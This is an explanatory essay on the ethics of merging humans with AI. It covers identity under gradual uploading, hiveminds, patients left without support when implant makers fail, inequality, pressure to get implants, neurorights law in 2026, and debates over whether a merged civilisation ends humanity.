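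Schneider prefers an experimental approach, the "chip test", in which doctors use chips to replace tissue in parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and see whether patients report that something is missing. The test could expose a faulty chip, but a chip that imitated the old tissue perfectly would produce the same reports as before, even if the patient had lost all experience. A reassuring result would therefore prove little in the case Chalmers describes, where the imitation is perfect.

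Critics can also accept that no single step kills Dave but deny that he survives them all. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough of them does. Dave might likewise survive to a smaller degree after each step. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so ordinary life might be gradually killing people too. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate to let anyone scan and destroy his brain all at once.

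### Whether slow change is safer

A woman of 60 has few of the memories and opinions she had at six, yet nobody thinks the child died. This is a good reason to doubt that great change alone ends a person. But her living brain lasted the whole time, making new atoms part of its own tissue, whereas Merge replaces the tissue. If a person is essentially a brain, replacing that tissue slowly still kills the person, though the moment of death becomes vague.

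On the psychological theory, the speed of merging may affect whether the person survives. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an event, from continuity, which is a chain of overlapping links. Suppose someone merges gradually, keeping 98 per cent of the previous month's memories and traits each month. They always closely resemble the person they were a month earlier, but after 60 months only 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent, of the original memories and traits remain. An overnight operation could produce exactly the same being but break the chain. If continuity is what matters, the person who merges gradually survives and the one who merges overnight may not. If instead direct connection to the original person is what matters, both have lost the same amount.

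Going slowly also lets a customer stop. But the person who decides in the fiftieth month is already very different from the one who bought the product, and may like the changes because they have altered what that person likes. Merging may also happen through a series of decisions, with no single one to reconsider. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) describes someone who adds a chip for working memory, years later adds another to connect to the internet, and keeps going. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Feeling unchanged is weak evidence of being the same person, since an upload would feel unchanged too. Feeling at one with a device, as one patient did with her brain implant, is also weak evidence.

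### If identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit, the most influential recent writer on personal identity, thought people should care about continuity rather than identity. As Weir explains, Parfit compared persons to nations. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity one demands, and once historians know what changed, the only question left is how to describe it. Parfit thought the same was true of persons, because he didn't believe in an indivisible soul that could make the answer definite. A customer with two uploads has all the continuity that one upload would provide, and Parfit asked how "a double success" could be a failure.

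This deals with the problem of copies, but Weir thinks it ruins the usual case for becoming posthuman. People want to be uploaded because they care a great deal about their own survival, and Parfit held that such concern makes sense only if identity is something deeper than continuity. Yet they expect uploading to work because they think identity is only a pattern of memories and traits. Weir argues that their reason for wanting to be uploaded is inconsistent with their reason for expecting it to work.

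The philosopher Ernest Sosa suggests that people who learn that identity is just continuity should start valuing continuity. He compares them to someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a six-sided solid with square faces, who should then start valuing such solids. Weir replies that someone who prized amethyst because they believed it magically prevented drunkenness may reasonably prize it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

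Weir's comparison fits better if most people believe in a deep self, as they seem to. But then the discovery also lowers the value of ordinary survival. A customer who declined Merge would reach old age only through the same kind of continuity, so Merge might still be the better of two disappointing options. Weir's dilemma is more damaging to the case for radical enhancement in particular. If continuity is worth having, more of it is better, which favours modest changes over the sweeping ones that make Merge attractive.

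Turner and Schneider also favour modest changes. They recommend using AI components to support healthy brain tissue without replacing it, and biological treatments to extend the life of the brain. They want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, and they suggest counselling like that offered before genetic tests. Kurzweil's extra neocortex could at first meet the condition that healthy tissue not be replaced, but Moravec's transfer could not, because it empties the skull.

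The advice depends on how much life the customer has to lose. Schneider told Horgan that she would keep to slow, biological enhancements but might try brain chips if a tumour were going to kill her within a month. Someone in that position would risk losing a few weeks of life, compared with perhaps fifty years for a healthy 30-year-old.

### Three brains and a falling block

The Library of Congress' *25 for 25, “Artificial You”* mentions another product in Schneider's shop, "Hive Mind", which lets customers experience the inner thoughts of people they love. When minds are joined, it can become unclear how many people there are and whether each has survived.

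Existing technology is a long way from this. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see a falling block and the gap it had to fill. The "receiver" could see the block but not the gap, and had to decide whether to rotate it. Each sender voted by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different speeds, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. The receiver then got a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, and saw a flash of light if the vote was "rotate" and no flash if it was "don't rotate". The receiver also answered using lights and electrodes, and the senders had a second round to correct any mistake.

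Five groups played 16 trials each and got 13 right on average, where guessing would give 8. The software also made one sender's message wrong in 10 of the 16 trials, and receivers learned to rely on the other sender. Each message carried at most one bit, as much as a person sends by nodding or shaking their head. The mutual information between the reliable sender's decisions and the receiver's was about 0.34 bits.

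BrainNet shows that people can cooperate through a direct link between their brains, without using their muscles. It doesn't show that their minds joined, because each participant knew which decision was theirs. The receiver weighed messages from two sources, as anyone with two advisers does.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see, and both react when someone hurts one of them. Krista also dislikes certain foods when Tatiana eats them. Their different tastes in food suggest that two people can share a great deal of experience without becoming one.

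### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* describes joined minds on two scales. Rational unity is the degree to which a group shares beliefs, goals and plans. Phenomenological unity is the degree to which its members share experiences. A well-run company has some rational unity, while the Hogan twins seem to have a lot of phenomenological unity. At the far end of both scales, the members dissolve into the group and no longer matter morally as separate individuals. Danaher and Petersen defend even this extreme as one desirable future among several. They ask readers to imagine a consensual version of the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs everyone it meets.

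They begin by arguing for moral humility: a white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have approved of slavery, so people today should consider that their own attachment to the individual may be wrong. That is a reason to listen, but it doesn't show how morality should change. Much of the moral progress since the 1700s came from giving rights to more individuals.

Their first argument for joining minds is intimacy, which they think separate minds can never fully achieve. Joined minds could also solve harder problems, which would help because research needs ever larger teams. A hivemind might behave more impartially than people, who favour themselves, because it has no separate selves to favour. Membership could also make life more meaningful and longer, as companies outlive their founders.

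The argument about problem-solving is the most practical, but it supports close cooperation more than complete union. BrainNet's receivers could discount a bad sender only because they could tell the senders apart. The argument from impartiality is weaker, because a hivemind that looked after all its members would be looking after itself and could still be selfish towards everyone outside. Danaher and Petersen doubt that intimacy requires two separate people, but someone who wants to be close to a partner usually wants the partner to remain a separate person.

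### Consent, privacy and disagreement

Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should join without consenting. Members who keep enough individuality should be free to withdraw. Danaher and Petersen find that dissolving completely is closest to voluntary euthanasia, although parts of the person would live on in the group. The logic of identity supports the comparison. If two people, *A* and *B*, became a single mind *C*, they couldn't both be *C*, because then *A* would have been *B* all along. Unless one of them has a better claim to be *C*, neither survives in the strict sense. On Parfit's view, each could still pass on much of what matters.

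Consent is also hard to give well. Zohny and Savulescu point out that merging can change what a person values, so someone who agrees beforehand can't fully know how they will judge the result. Danaher and Petersen suggest trying moderate degrees of union first. Another safeguard is an advance directive, a written instruction to disconnect if, for example, the person abandons certain core values. But by then the merged person might be content and refuse to disconnect, and Zohny and Savulescu admit that directives are poorly suited to resolving such a conflict.

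Partial mergers could reduce privacy. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a patient called Sarah, whose partner secretly stimulates her brain whenever she begins to doubt their relationship. She mistakes the renewed attachment for her own feeling. Zohny and Savulescu note that a log of everything the interface does might make this abuse easier to prove than ordinary manipulation, unless the partner hacked the software.

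They are less worried about shared memories. They would treat a disagreement over whether one partner may reveal an experience the other considers private like a dispute about a holiday the two took together. That works for events but less well for thoughts, because people on holiday together don't usually find out everything the other was thinking about them.

When partly merged people disagree, Zohny and Savulescu would let them "divorce", since nobody should have to share their experiences. They also describe a stranger case, in which a fully merged pair separates for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants antidepressants, but one or both of the separate people don't. Ethicists would then have to weigh the wishes of up to three people in two bodies. Danaher and Petersen point out that single minds have conflicts too. But when one person has two conflicting wishes, neither is permanently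 suppressed, whereas Zohny and Savulescu fear that one linked mind could dominate another in this way. Bernal expected his compound minds to preserve some individuality, so someone would at least still be able to object.

### Mergers that leave fewer people

Altman's 2017 essay pictured all humans and machines as one large team. *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, an August 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, criticises the usual assumption that a merger will keep adding members. Under pressure from very advanced technology, people might choose a "consolidative merger", in which several persons become one and the population shrinks without anyone being killed in the usual sense. If everyone alive paired off and merged, and the resulting minds kept doing the same, only 33 rounds would leave a single mind.

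Most of the evidence in the essay comes from fiction. In Grace Walker's novel *The Merge* (2025), a government effectively forces pairs of people to share one body. In J. G. Ballard's *The Unlimited Dream Company* (1979), the hero sets out to absorb a town, then London and then England. The essay also uses examples from physics, such as Ostwald ripening, in which large particles grow while small ones dissolve. The novels show that people can imagine such a future, but neither they nor the physics examples show that many people would choose it.

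One of the essay's main examples even suggests the opposite. In Egan's story "Closer", two lovers swap bodies and finally merge into one mind. But the merger lasts only a few hours, and the couple part afterwards because they know each other so completely that being together feels like being alone.

The essay is more useful as a warning about Musk's plan, in which billions of human-AI pairs keep one another in check. That plan depends on the pairs staying separate, because every complete merger would remove one independent mind. If only one mind were left, nobody could tell it when it was wrong.

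## Who owns the link, who gets it and who can refuse

Musk's hope that billions of merged people would keep one another in check depends on each of them controlling their own link. But a company would build the link and might later stop supporting it, the rich might get it years before anyone else, and employers or governments might make it hard to refuse. Some of this has already happened to people with medical implants.

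### The patient who lost her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, was 49 when surgeons in Melbourne gave her an experimental brain implant in November 2010. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain that sent signals to a unit in her chest, which passed them to a receiver she carried. After recording about half a dozen of her seizures, the software learned to recognise what came before them, and a red light warned her about 15 minutes ahead. She then took a drug that stopped the seizure. She had been having about three a month, and during the two-year trial she had none, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. "We became one," she said of the device.

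NeuroVista, the Seattle company that made Leggett's implant, ran out of money after spending $70 million. Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) reports that the company refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Leggett was the last participant to have the device removed, and her seizures came back.

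Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, draw on interviews with one participant over six years. She felt more able to act with the implant and suffered lasting distress after losing it. They argue that a new person emerged when patient and machine were joined, and that the company treated this person as less than a full legal person. Ienca compares removing such a device without consent to taking someone's organ.

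Other patients in the trial felt differently. The device worked remarkably well for only three of the ten people who completed it. Hannah Galvin, a former dancer in her twenties, hated hers because it kept flashing, correctly, for as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She became depressed and was relieved when surgeons took it out. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications, 83 per cent of which reported removals because of medical complications such as infection. Few looked at psychological harm, and most of those that did lacked a thorough assessment from before the operation. Losing an implant can devastate someone, but nobody knows how often it does.

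*Non-voluntary BCI explantation* examines whether removing Leggett's implant violated her rights, including those to mental integrity and psychological continuity. It considers the device both as part of her mind and as a support for it. The difference may matter in court, but she lost the same abilities either way. A right to keep the implant would not have been enough. She also needed someone with a duty to keep it working, because its battery lasted three years and nobody would have been there to replace it or to deal with a fault.

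Leggett's implant only gave warnings, and she decided how to respond. Someone whose memory or reasoning ran partly on a company's servers would have more to lose, and the company could cut off access without surgery.

### Bionic eyes without a maker

Second Sight, a company in California, sold its Argus II implant to more than 350 blind people. A camera on a pair of glasses sent a 60-pixel picture to electrodes in the eye. Users could make out a doorway or the white lines of a pedestrian crossing. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that in July 2019 the company wrote to users that it would stop making the implant but continue to support it for years. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its equipment, all without telling users.

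The company kept a small stock of spare glasses and processors, but nobody could repair the part inside the eye. Ross Doerr had received his implant in 2019. When his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he could not find out whether an MRI scan would be safe. He said he had learned that "lifetime support" lasts only as long as the company that promises it.

Implants could also fail while Second Sight was still in business. Barbara Campbell's permanently stopped working in a New York subway station in 2013. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic later followed up 13 users and found that none still used the device, though nearly half said they would choose it again.

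Second Sight had moved on to Orion, an implant for the visual part of the brain, which five people had in 2022. The technology has since passed from one corporate owner to another. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports that the latest company planning to take it over is ClearOne, which used to make conferencing equipment and has sold that business but kept its stock market listing. ClearOne had $220,000 in cash at the end of 2025. The deal is meant to raise $10 million to $15 million, perhaps a tenth of the cost of bringing Orion to market.

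### What a maker owes its users

American courts have given people in this position little help. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 case in which Parkinson's patients sued the drug company Amgen for ending their supply of an experimental treatment. The court found that Amgen had made them no clear promise and was not a party to the consent forms they had signed. US courts have so far refused to recognise a freestanding right to experimental treatments, and they typically reject claims against sponsors for ending access after a trial. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, asks sponsors to plan for post-trial access, but patients can't enforce the code.

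Negligence claims have a different weakness. Courts usually judge doctors by the custom of their profession, and Saver and Saver find that the custom with experimental implants is to offer little support after surgery. An industry that routinely abandons its users therefore lowers the standard by which courts judge it.

Saver and Saver recommend that companies put money in escrow before a trial begins. They also recommend common technical standards so that one firm can service another's devices. The standards matter because money isn't always the obstacle. When Autonomic Technologies stopped its trials of a headache implant in 2019, more than 700 users could not get permission to adjust the software that kept their devices working. They got it only after another company bought the rights. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep such rights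 once a device, and the AI that runs it, has become part of someone's body.

Saver and Saver warn that heavy obligations could also deter small companies from developing implants. That would be a serious loss for patients who can't move or speak, but a much smaller one for healthy customers who want to keep up with AI. Regulators could therefore reasonably demand more from companies selling human-machine mergers than from those treating paralysis.

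### An early lead that grows

An article in The Conversation argues that transhumanism, if it develops in a world as unequal as today's, will probably make inequality much worse. Even without bad intentions, people who merge early would earn more, invest the difference and buy better upgrades, which would raise their earnings again.

Suppose the wealth of merged people grows by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 3 per cent. After five years, the ratio between them has risen by a factor of (1.10/1.03)⁵, or about 1.39. If the price of merging then falls and everybody merges, both groups grow at 10 per cent and the ratio stays at its new level. If merged people instead doubled their resources every year while everyone else stood still, the same five-year delay would multiply the ratio by 2⁵, or 32.

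Kurzweil usually answers that only the rich can afford a technology while it works badly, and that it becomes cheap by the time it works well. A lot of evidence supports this. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost almost $4,000 in 1984, and most adults in the world now have a far better one. Reading a person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today. Merge Labs hopes to reach the general public eventually.

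The price of implants may not fall the same way, because surgery gets cheaper much more slowly than chips do. Saver and Saver cite an estimate that replacing an obsolete spinal implant costs about $40,000. A device outside the skull would avoid most of this expense.

The larger doubt is that early owners of superhuman intelligence could use it to keep others from getting it, which someone who bought a phone in 1984 could not do with the phone. They could buy up the chips and electricity that latecomers need, or win changes in the law that protect their position. The value of intelligence also depends partly on how much other people have. A cheap, five-year-old link might diagnose an illness as well as anyone could want but be of little use in a lawsuit against someone with the newest model. The history of prices therefore gives good reason to expect that most people will eventually get a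 useful link, but little reason to expect that it will be equal to everyone else's.

Leads also erode, because ideas leak and rivals copy them. Other countries copied Britain's early industry, but that took decades, and Britain used its lead to build an empire in the meantime.

### Choosing the first upload

Uploading could make a lead grow fastest, because engineers could copy an upload and run every copy at high speed. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) assume that an upload would start with its donor's memories and values and then become superintelligent, so they say choosing the donor is like "deciding what sort of god we would like to have".

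Feygin and colleagues propose choosing whom to upload through a three-stage search rather than a popular election. Organisers would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65, give them long personality tests, and then have the best candidates live with the research team for as long as funding allowed. Their ideal candidate is compassionate, has little interest in power and knows AI research well. They would prefer to upload several safety researchers at once, in case one goes wrong. They would exclude members of the research team and their relatives, as well as people with violent convictions or diagnoses such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

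Excluding everyone with a particular diagnosis is crude, since many people with bipolar disorder are kind and responsible. A more serious problem is that the tests, such as living in a shared house, only show how someone behaves among equals who can answer back. A superintelligent upload would have no equals, so the tests can't show what that person would do with unlimited power.

The proposal also leaves open who would run the search. Feygin and colleagues want a global effort but expect that a much less diverse group will probably do it. A company or army that had paid for the first upload would have strong reasons to pick one of its own people, and no existing body could overrule it. Feygin and colleagues also suggest that uploading might start as an activity for the wealthy and later become a necessity for the masses, especially if the Earth became unlivable, but that it might still not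 be available to everyone.

### Pressure to merge

A government could legally require people to merge with machines. States already compel some medical procedures. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination, on the grounds that his refusal endangered other people. A government at war might likewise argue that a pilot without an implant endangers the rest of the squadron.

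This kind of compulsion is at least visible. People can challenge the order or sue whoever imposed it, and legislators can ban it in advance. Wisconsin banned compulsory microchip implants in 2006, before any large employer had tried to impose them.

Labour markets can have nearly the same effect as an order to merge. *We're only human after all*, a critique of research on "human-centred" AI, describes the pressure people feel to combine with AI because those who don't will be slower than those who do. If merged accountants could finish a week's work in a day, a firm could put pressure on the others to get implants simply by paying for results. Wisconsin's law would not help an unmerged accountant, because nobody would have required an implant.

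Sport deals with a similar problem by banning doping, which protects athletes who don't want to take drugs from having to compete against those who do. The ban works, as far as it does, because organisers control who may compete and can test them. No organiser controls the world's labour market, and a country that banned merged workers could lose business to one that welcomed them. Governments could more easily make refusal affordable, by giving people an income that doesn't depend on work and keeping public services open to those without a link.

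The pressure might not last. If the human part of a joined system becomes a bottleneck, employers will eventually prefer AI alone to merged workers. Anyone who had brain surgery to keep a job would then lose the job but still have the implant. They would also depend on its maker, as Leggett did, so the freedom to refuse has to include a safe way to give up the implant.

### Could brain links make a dictatorship permanent?

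Dictatorships have often ended or softened because people hid their doubts until it was safe to act on them. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that succession is a particular weakness of totalitarian states, because the men who replaced Stalin and Mao no longer wanted to govern in the same way. He suggested that brain scans might one day help a ruling party screen out secret sceptics.

A brain-computer interface that reads from the brain could reveal disloyalty before anyone acted on it, and one that writes to the brain might weaken the wish to rebel. Whoever designs and installs an implant decides where it reads and writes, and its user may have no way to check. A government that controlled everyone's interfaces and had no foreign rivals might last indefinitely.

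The weakest step is from brain signals to political beliefs. Today's decoders work on willing people who help to calibrate them. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a brain scanner to recover the gist of stories that volunteers were listening to, but only after each had spent about 16 hours in the scanner. The decoder failed on people it had not been trained on, and volunteers could defeat it by silently counting or naming animals. Better sensors might overcome such resistance, but a belief about the government is still harder to identify than a story someone is hearing at that moment.

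Errors would also be damaging. If 100 of a regime's 10,000 officials were disloyal, and a test were right about 95 per cent of both loyal and disloyal officials, it would catch 95 disloyal officials and wrongly accuse 495 loyal ones. About five in six of the accused would be innocent. A ruthless leader might accept that, as Stalin did in his purges, and fear of the test might silence people even if it didn't work. But a government that keeps punishing its supporters gives them a reason to turn on it.

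In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies were already putting brain sensors in workers' caps to detect fatigue and strong emotions. Sensors under a cap pick up a faint and noisy signal, so there was good reason to doubt the results. For now, a government looking for dissidents can learn more from their phones.

A state would face a huge undertaking if it had to put a device into every head by force. It would be far easier if people had already bought links to keep their jobs, because the government could then demand access from the companies that ran them. The devices wouldn't stop a dictator from dying, and whoever operated them might use them to choose the successor.

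### What the law covers in 2026

Neurorights are proposed or existing legal protections for the brain and mind, such as rights to mental privacy and mental integrity. In 2021, Chile became the first country to add this kind of protection to its constitution. The amendment requires technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and it requires the law to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

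Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, had bought an Emotiv headset, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Emotiv, a US company, stored his data in its cloud and kept the right to use it in anonymised form for research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to check whether the headset complied with Chilean rules. The case shows that a court can enforce neurorights against a foreign company. Girardi could take the headset off, so the court did not have to consider what happens when someone depends on the device.

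UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers more of the risks than any national law does, but it is not binding. Under the recommendation, governments should keep the technology affordable, children should not use it for non-medical purposes, and employers should not use it to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff. The European Union's AI Act, which does bind employers, bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

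The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers information held by healthcare providers, insurers and some of their business partners. Saver and Saver point out that an implant may instead send its data to the manufacturer, where HIPAA may not apply. Colorado, California and Montana have passed laws on neural data, but most states have not. Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it might not apply to a company that studied a user's moods for another purpose.

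At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a medical implant is safe and effective. An expert quoted by The Debrief said the agency is not equipped to deal with privacy, freedom of thought or discrimination, and called for several agencies to share the work. The MIND Act, a bill three senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data, but would not itself give people new rights over their implants.

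| Risk | Rules that reach it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A maker abandons its users | Research ethics codes and rules on informed consent | Who must keep the device working, and who pays |
| A company exploits brain data | Chile's constitution and some US state laws | Most US states, and uses that fall outside legal definitions |
| An employer monitors workers' brains | The EU's ban on inferring emotions; UNESCO's advice | Other kinds of monitoring, and consent that workers feel unable to refuse |
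| Only the rich can merge | UNESCO's advice on affordability | Any duty to provide equal access |
| An employer requires an implant | Microchip bans in states such as Wisconsin, if courts apply them to brain implants | Workers who merge because they can't otherwise compete |
| A government uses links to suppress dissent | Constitutional rights | What happens when the government controls the courts |

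The rules are strongest on data because legislators could adapt existing privacy laws. Advocates of merging promise much more than an exchange of data, and the law has hardly begun to deal with companies that supply part of a customer's mind.

### Superintelligence in everyone's hands

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks the greater danger is keeping superintelligence away from individuals. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasts two futures. In one, a few organisations control superintelligence and use it to automate all valuable work, and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". In the other, which he wants Meta to build, everyone has a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He expects people to use it mainly through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. Constant reliance on such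 a device is a merger only in a shallow sense, but his argument applies equally to implants.

Zuckerberg is right about the weakness of a dole, because people who receive everything from one institution can't easily oppose it. This is also the fear behind gradual disempowerment. Individuals with capable assistants could start businesses, check official claims and organise against abuses. His proposal also avoids one of Musk's difficulties, because glasses need no surgery and the wearer can take them off.

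But people who can use a superintelligence don't necessarily control it. If a billion personal assistants ran on Meta's computers, the company could change all of them in one update, and users might not notice that the advice they got had shifted. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it would have a commercial reason to influence the people its assistants had the most information about. Power would look widely spread but depend on one company. If Meta failed or lost interest, its users would be in much the same position as Second Sight's.

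Even if everyone had equal access to an assistant, power would still be unequal, because a person with one assistant would face companies that could afford to run a million.

People would have firmer control if they could run the AI on their own hardware, or at least move its memories and settings to a competitor. Publishing the models would help, but anyone could then remove their safeguards, and Zuckerberg writes that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases. Any control Meta keeps to prevent misuse, however, reduces the power his plan gives people.

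## Whether a merged civilisation continues humanity or ends it

Even if everyone who wanted a link had one and controlled it, people would disagree about whether a completed merger meant that humanity had grown up or died out.

### Three outcomes

A civilisation's attempt to merge with machines could have three outcomes. Humans could disappear and leave nothing behind, disappear but leave posthuman successors, or persist beside merged beings, either as the majority or as a few small communities.

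The philosopher Émile Torres calls it terminal extinction when *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, and final extinction when it also leaves no successors. In Salon (2023), Torres imagines a society where people alter their genes, connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. This extinction would be terminal but not final, because the altered people would be successors.

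Whether humanity has survived in that example depends on what "humanity" means. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) contrasts the narrow meaning, *Homo sapiens*, with broader ones. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants with at least comparable moral status as human, even if they are another species or not biological.

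| Outcome | If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* | If it includes descendants of comparable moral status |
|---|---|---|
| Humans disappear and leave nothing | Extinction | Extinction |
| Humans disappear and leave posthuman successors | Extinction | Survival, if the successors qualify |
| Humans persist beside merged beings | Survival | Survival |

Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would, oddly, count as surviving even if an AI killed everyone and carried on by itself. He would still call that a catastrophe if it destroyed the chance of a good future, but the example shows that people who all say humanity must survive may agree on very little.

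People also describe the same outcome in opposite terms. Altman imagines people living as software and calls it survival, while Torres calls it extinction. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* lists posthumanity as an alternative to extinction, not a form of it. Transhumanists themselves have described the change both ways. According to Farman's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, Julian Huxley hoped the species would transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Robert Ettinger, who pioneered freezing bodies for later revival, instead wrote in 1989 of a break in history between humanity and "transhumanity".

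Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still get about 2 per cent of their DNA from them. Yet hardly anyone would say that the Neanderthals survived by merging with a more successful species. Advocates of merging with machines can reply that Neanderthals passed on genes but, as far as anyone knows, no stories or laws, whereas merged people could keep all of their culture. Humanity's survival in that sense would depend on whether merged people still cared about that culture.

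### Torres's case against the merge

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that Altman's merge would end the species it is supposed to save. Altman said in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. He later signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Torres's argument, including the steps in the earlier Truthdig article, runs roughly as follows:

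1. A completed merge means uploading.
2. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories until individuals blurred together, so they would be a new species.
3. People who refuse to upload, or who are too poor to be let in, will die out.
4. A completed merge therefore ends *Homo sapiens*, even though it leaves successors.

Torres has good reason to say that uploads would be a new species. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defines a species as a set of beings who are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another, and software wouldn't meet that definition. But someone with a brain implant could still have children with an unmerged partner, so the argument doesn't apply to every merger. Altman's wish for "one team" doesn't have to mean uploading either, since a team can include different kinds of being. Torres argues that it does, because a superintelligence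 can't become biological and so people must become digital.

Torres also attributes to Altman the view that AI and merged people will enslave everyone else, who will then fade away. Altman doesn't say this in the quoted remarks. He spoke of enslavement in a world where nobody merges, and of people fading away if they serve only as a "biological bootloader" for digital minds. But his reasoning does lead to a similar conclusion. If two species that both want to dominate are bound to fight, merged and unmerged people will fight too, and the unmerged will probably lose.

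### From some people merging to the end of the species

A species can survive even if most of its members leave it. Torres notes in a 2025 article that a population may need as few as 150 people or as many as 40,000 to have enough genetic diversity to last. If 99.9 per cent of eight billion people merged, eight million would remain, which is 200 times the higher estimate.

Those eight million could still dwindle if their children kept merging. Suppose women have *f* children on average, where 2.1 keeps a population steady, and a share *m* of each generation merges before having children. Starting from *N*₀ people, the unmerged population after *g* generations is:

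*N*₀ × [(*f*/2.1) × (1 − *m*)]*ᵍ*

If fertility stays at 2.1 children per woman and half of each generation merges, the unmerged population falls from eight billion to below 40,000 after 18 generations, or about 540 years. If a tenth merges, this takes 116 generations, or about 3,500 years. In a community where women have six children, the unmerged population keeps growing unless more than 65 per cent of each generation merges. The Amish, who refuse many modern technologies, number about 400,000 in North America, and their population has been doubling roughly every twenty years.

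Voluntary merging alone is therefore unlikely to end the species soon. For that to happen, merged beings would probably have to take the land and energy that other people need, stop them having children or kill them. If billionaires keep the masses out, as Torres claims they will, extinction through merging becomes less likely, because nearly everyone would remain human unless the merged minority destroyed them. Torres points to the gated communities and bunkers of the very rich, but these show a wish for distance, not a plan to destroy anyone. Still, extinction might not require a plan. The Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, and although researchers dispute the cause, nobody may have intended it.

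Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and involuntary early deaths it causes. On a "further-loss view", it is also bad because of what the world would then lack. Parfit, for example, thought that killing the last 1 per cent of humanity would be far worse than killing the first 99 per cent, because it would prevent all future generations from existing.

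Torres holds a qualified equivalence view, on which the end of *Homo sapiens* would not in itself be bad if everyone freely chose to upload and nobody suffered. The stronger part of Torres's critique therefore concerns coercion and exclusion, and one can accept it without deciding whether uploads are human. Someone with a further-loss view has to ask whether posthumans would preserve what made human life valuable.

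### What people would stop valuing

Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that radically enhanced people probably would not remain human. He opposes radical enhancement, which his summary, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), defines as raising human attributes and abilities far beyond what is currently possible. He accepts more moderate enhancements.

Agar's main claim is that some values are relative to a species. Human friendships, art and even morality suit beings with human bodies, minds and lifespans, and they matter from a human point of view. Someone who changed all three might stop caring about their partner or life's work. Agar thinks people deciding now should count that change as a loss, even if they would be content afterwards. Bostrom expects posthumans still to enjoy chess, but Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar and points out that few humans enjoy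 picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do.

One reply is that being human now is not by itself a reason to stay human. Children also lose interest in things they love, and a ten-year-old who refused to grow up because adults rarely play hide-and-seek would be making a mistake. The analogy is imperfect, because children can see what adults are like and their friends grow up with them, while nobody can yet report what radical enhancement is like, and a person who underwent it might leave behind everyone they loved.

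Agar therefore wants advocates to show that the bad outcomes he describes are avoidable before anyone proceeds. This is too strict as a general rule, because refusing enhancement also has downsides, including deaths from ageing that enhancement might have prevented. His argument works better as a reason for someone with a happy life to be wary of changing everything at once. It is much weaker for someone who is dying or who already finds human life too limited.

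### The religious objection

The Catholic Church objects to the goal of merging humans with machines, whatever the method. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which Pope Francis approved, argues that transhumanists and posthumanists treat the body as an obstacle. In Catholic teaching, a person is a unity of body and soul, and the body shares in human dignity. Moving a mind into a computer would therefore not free the person, because the body is part of the person.

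The Vatican also warns against treating AI as a greater "Other" with which to share existence and responsibilities, a phrase that comes close to describing a merger. It considers this a form of idolatry, in which people become enslaved to something they made.

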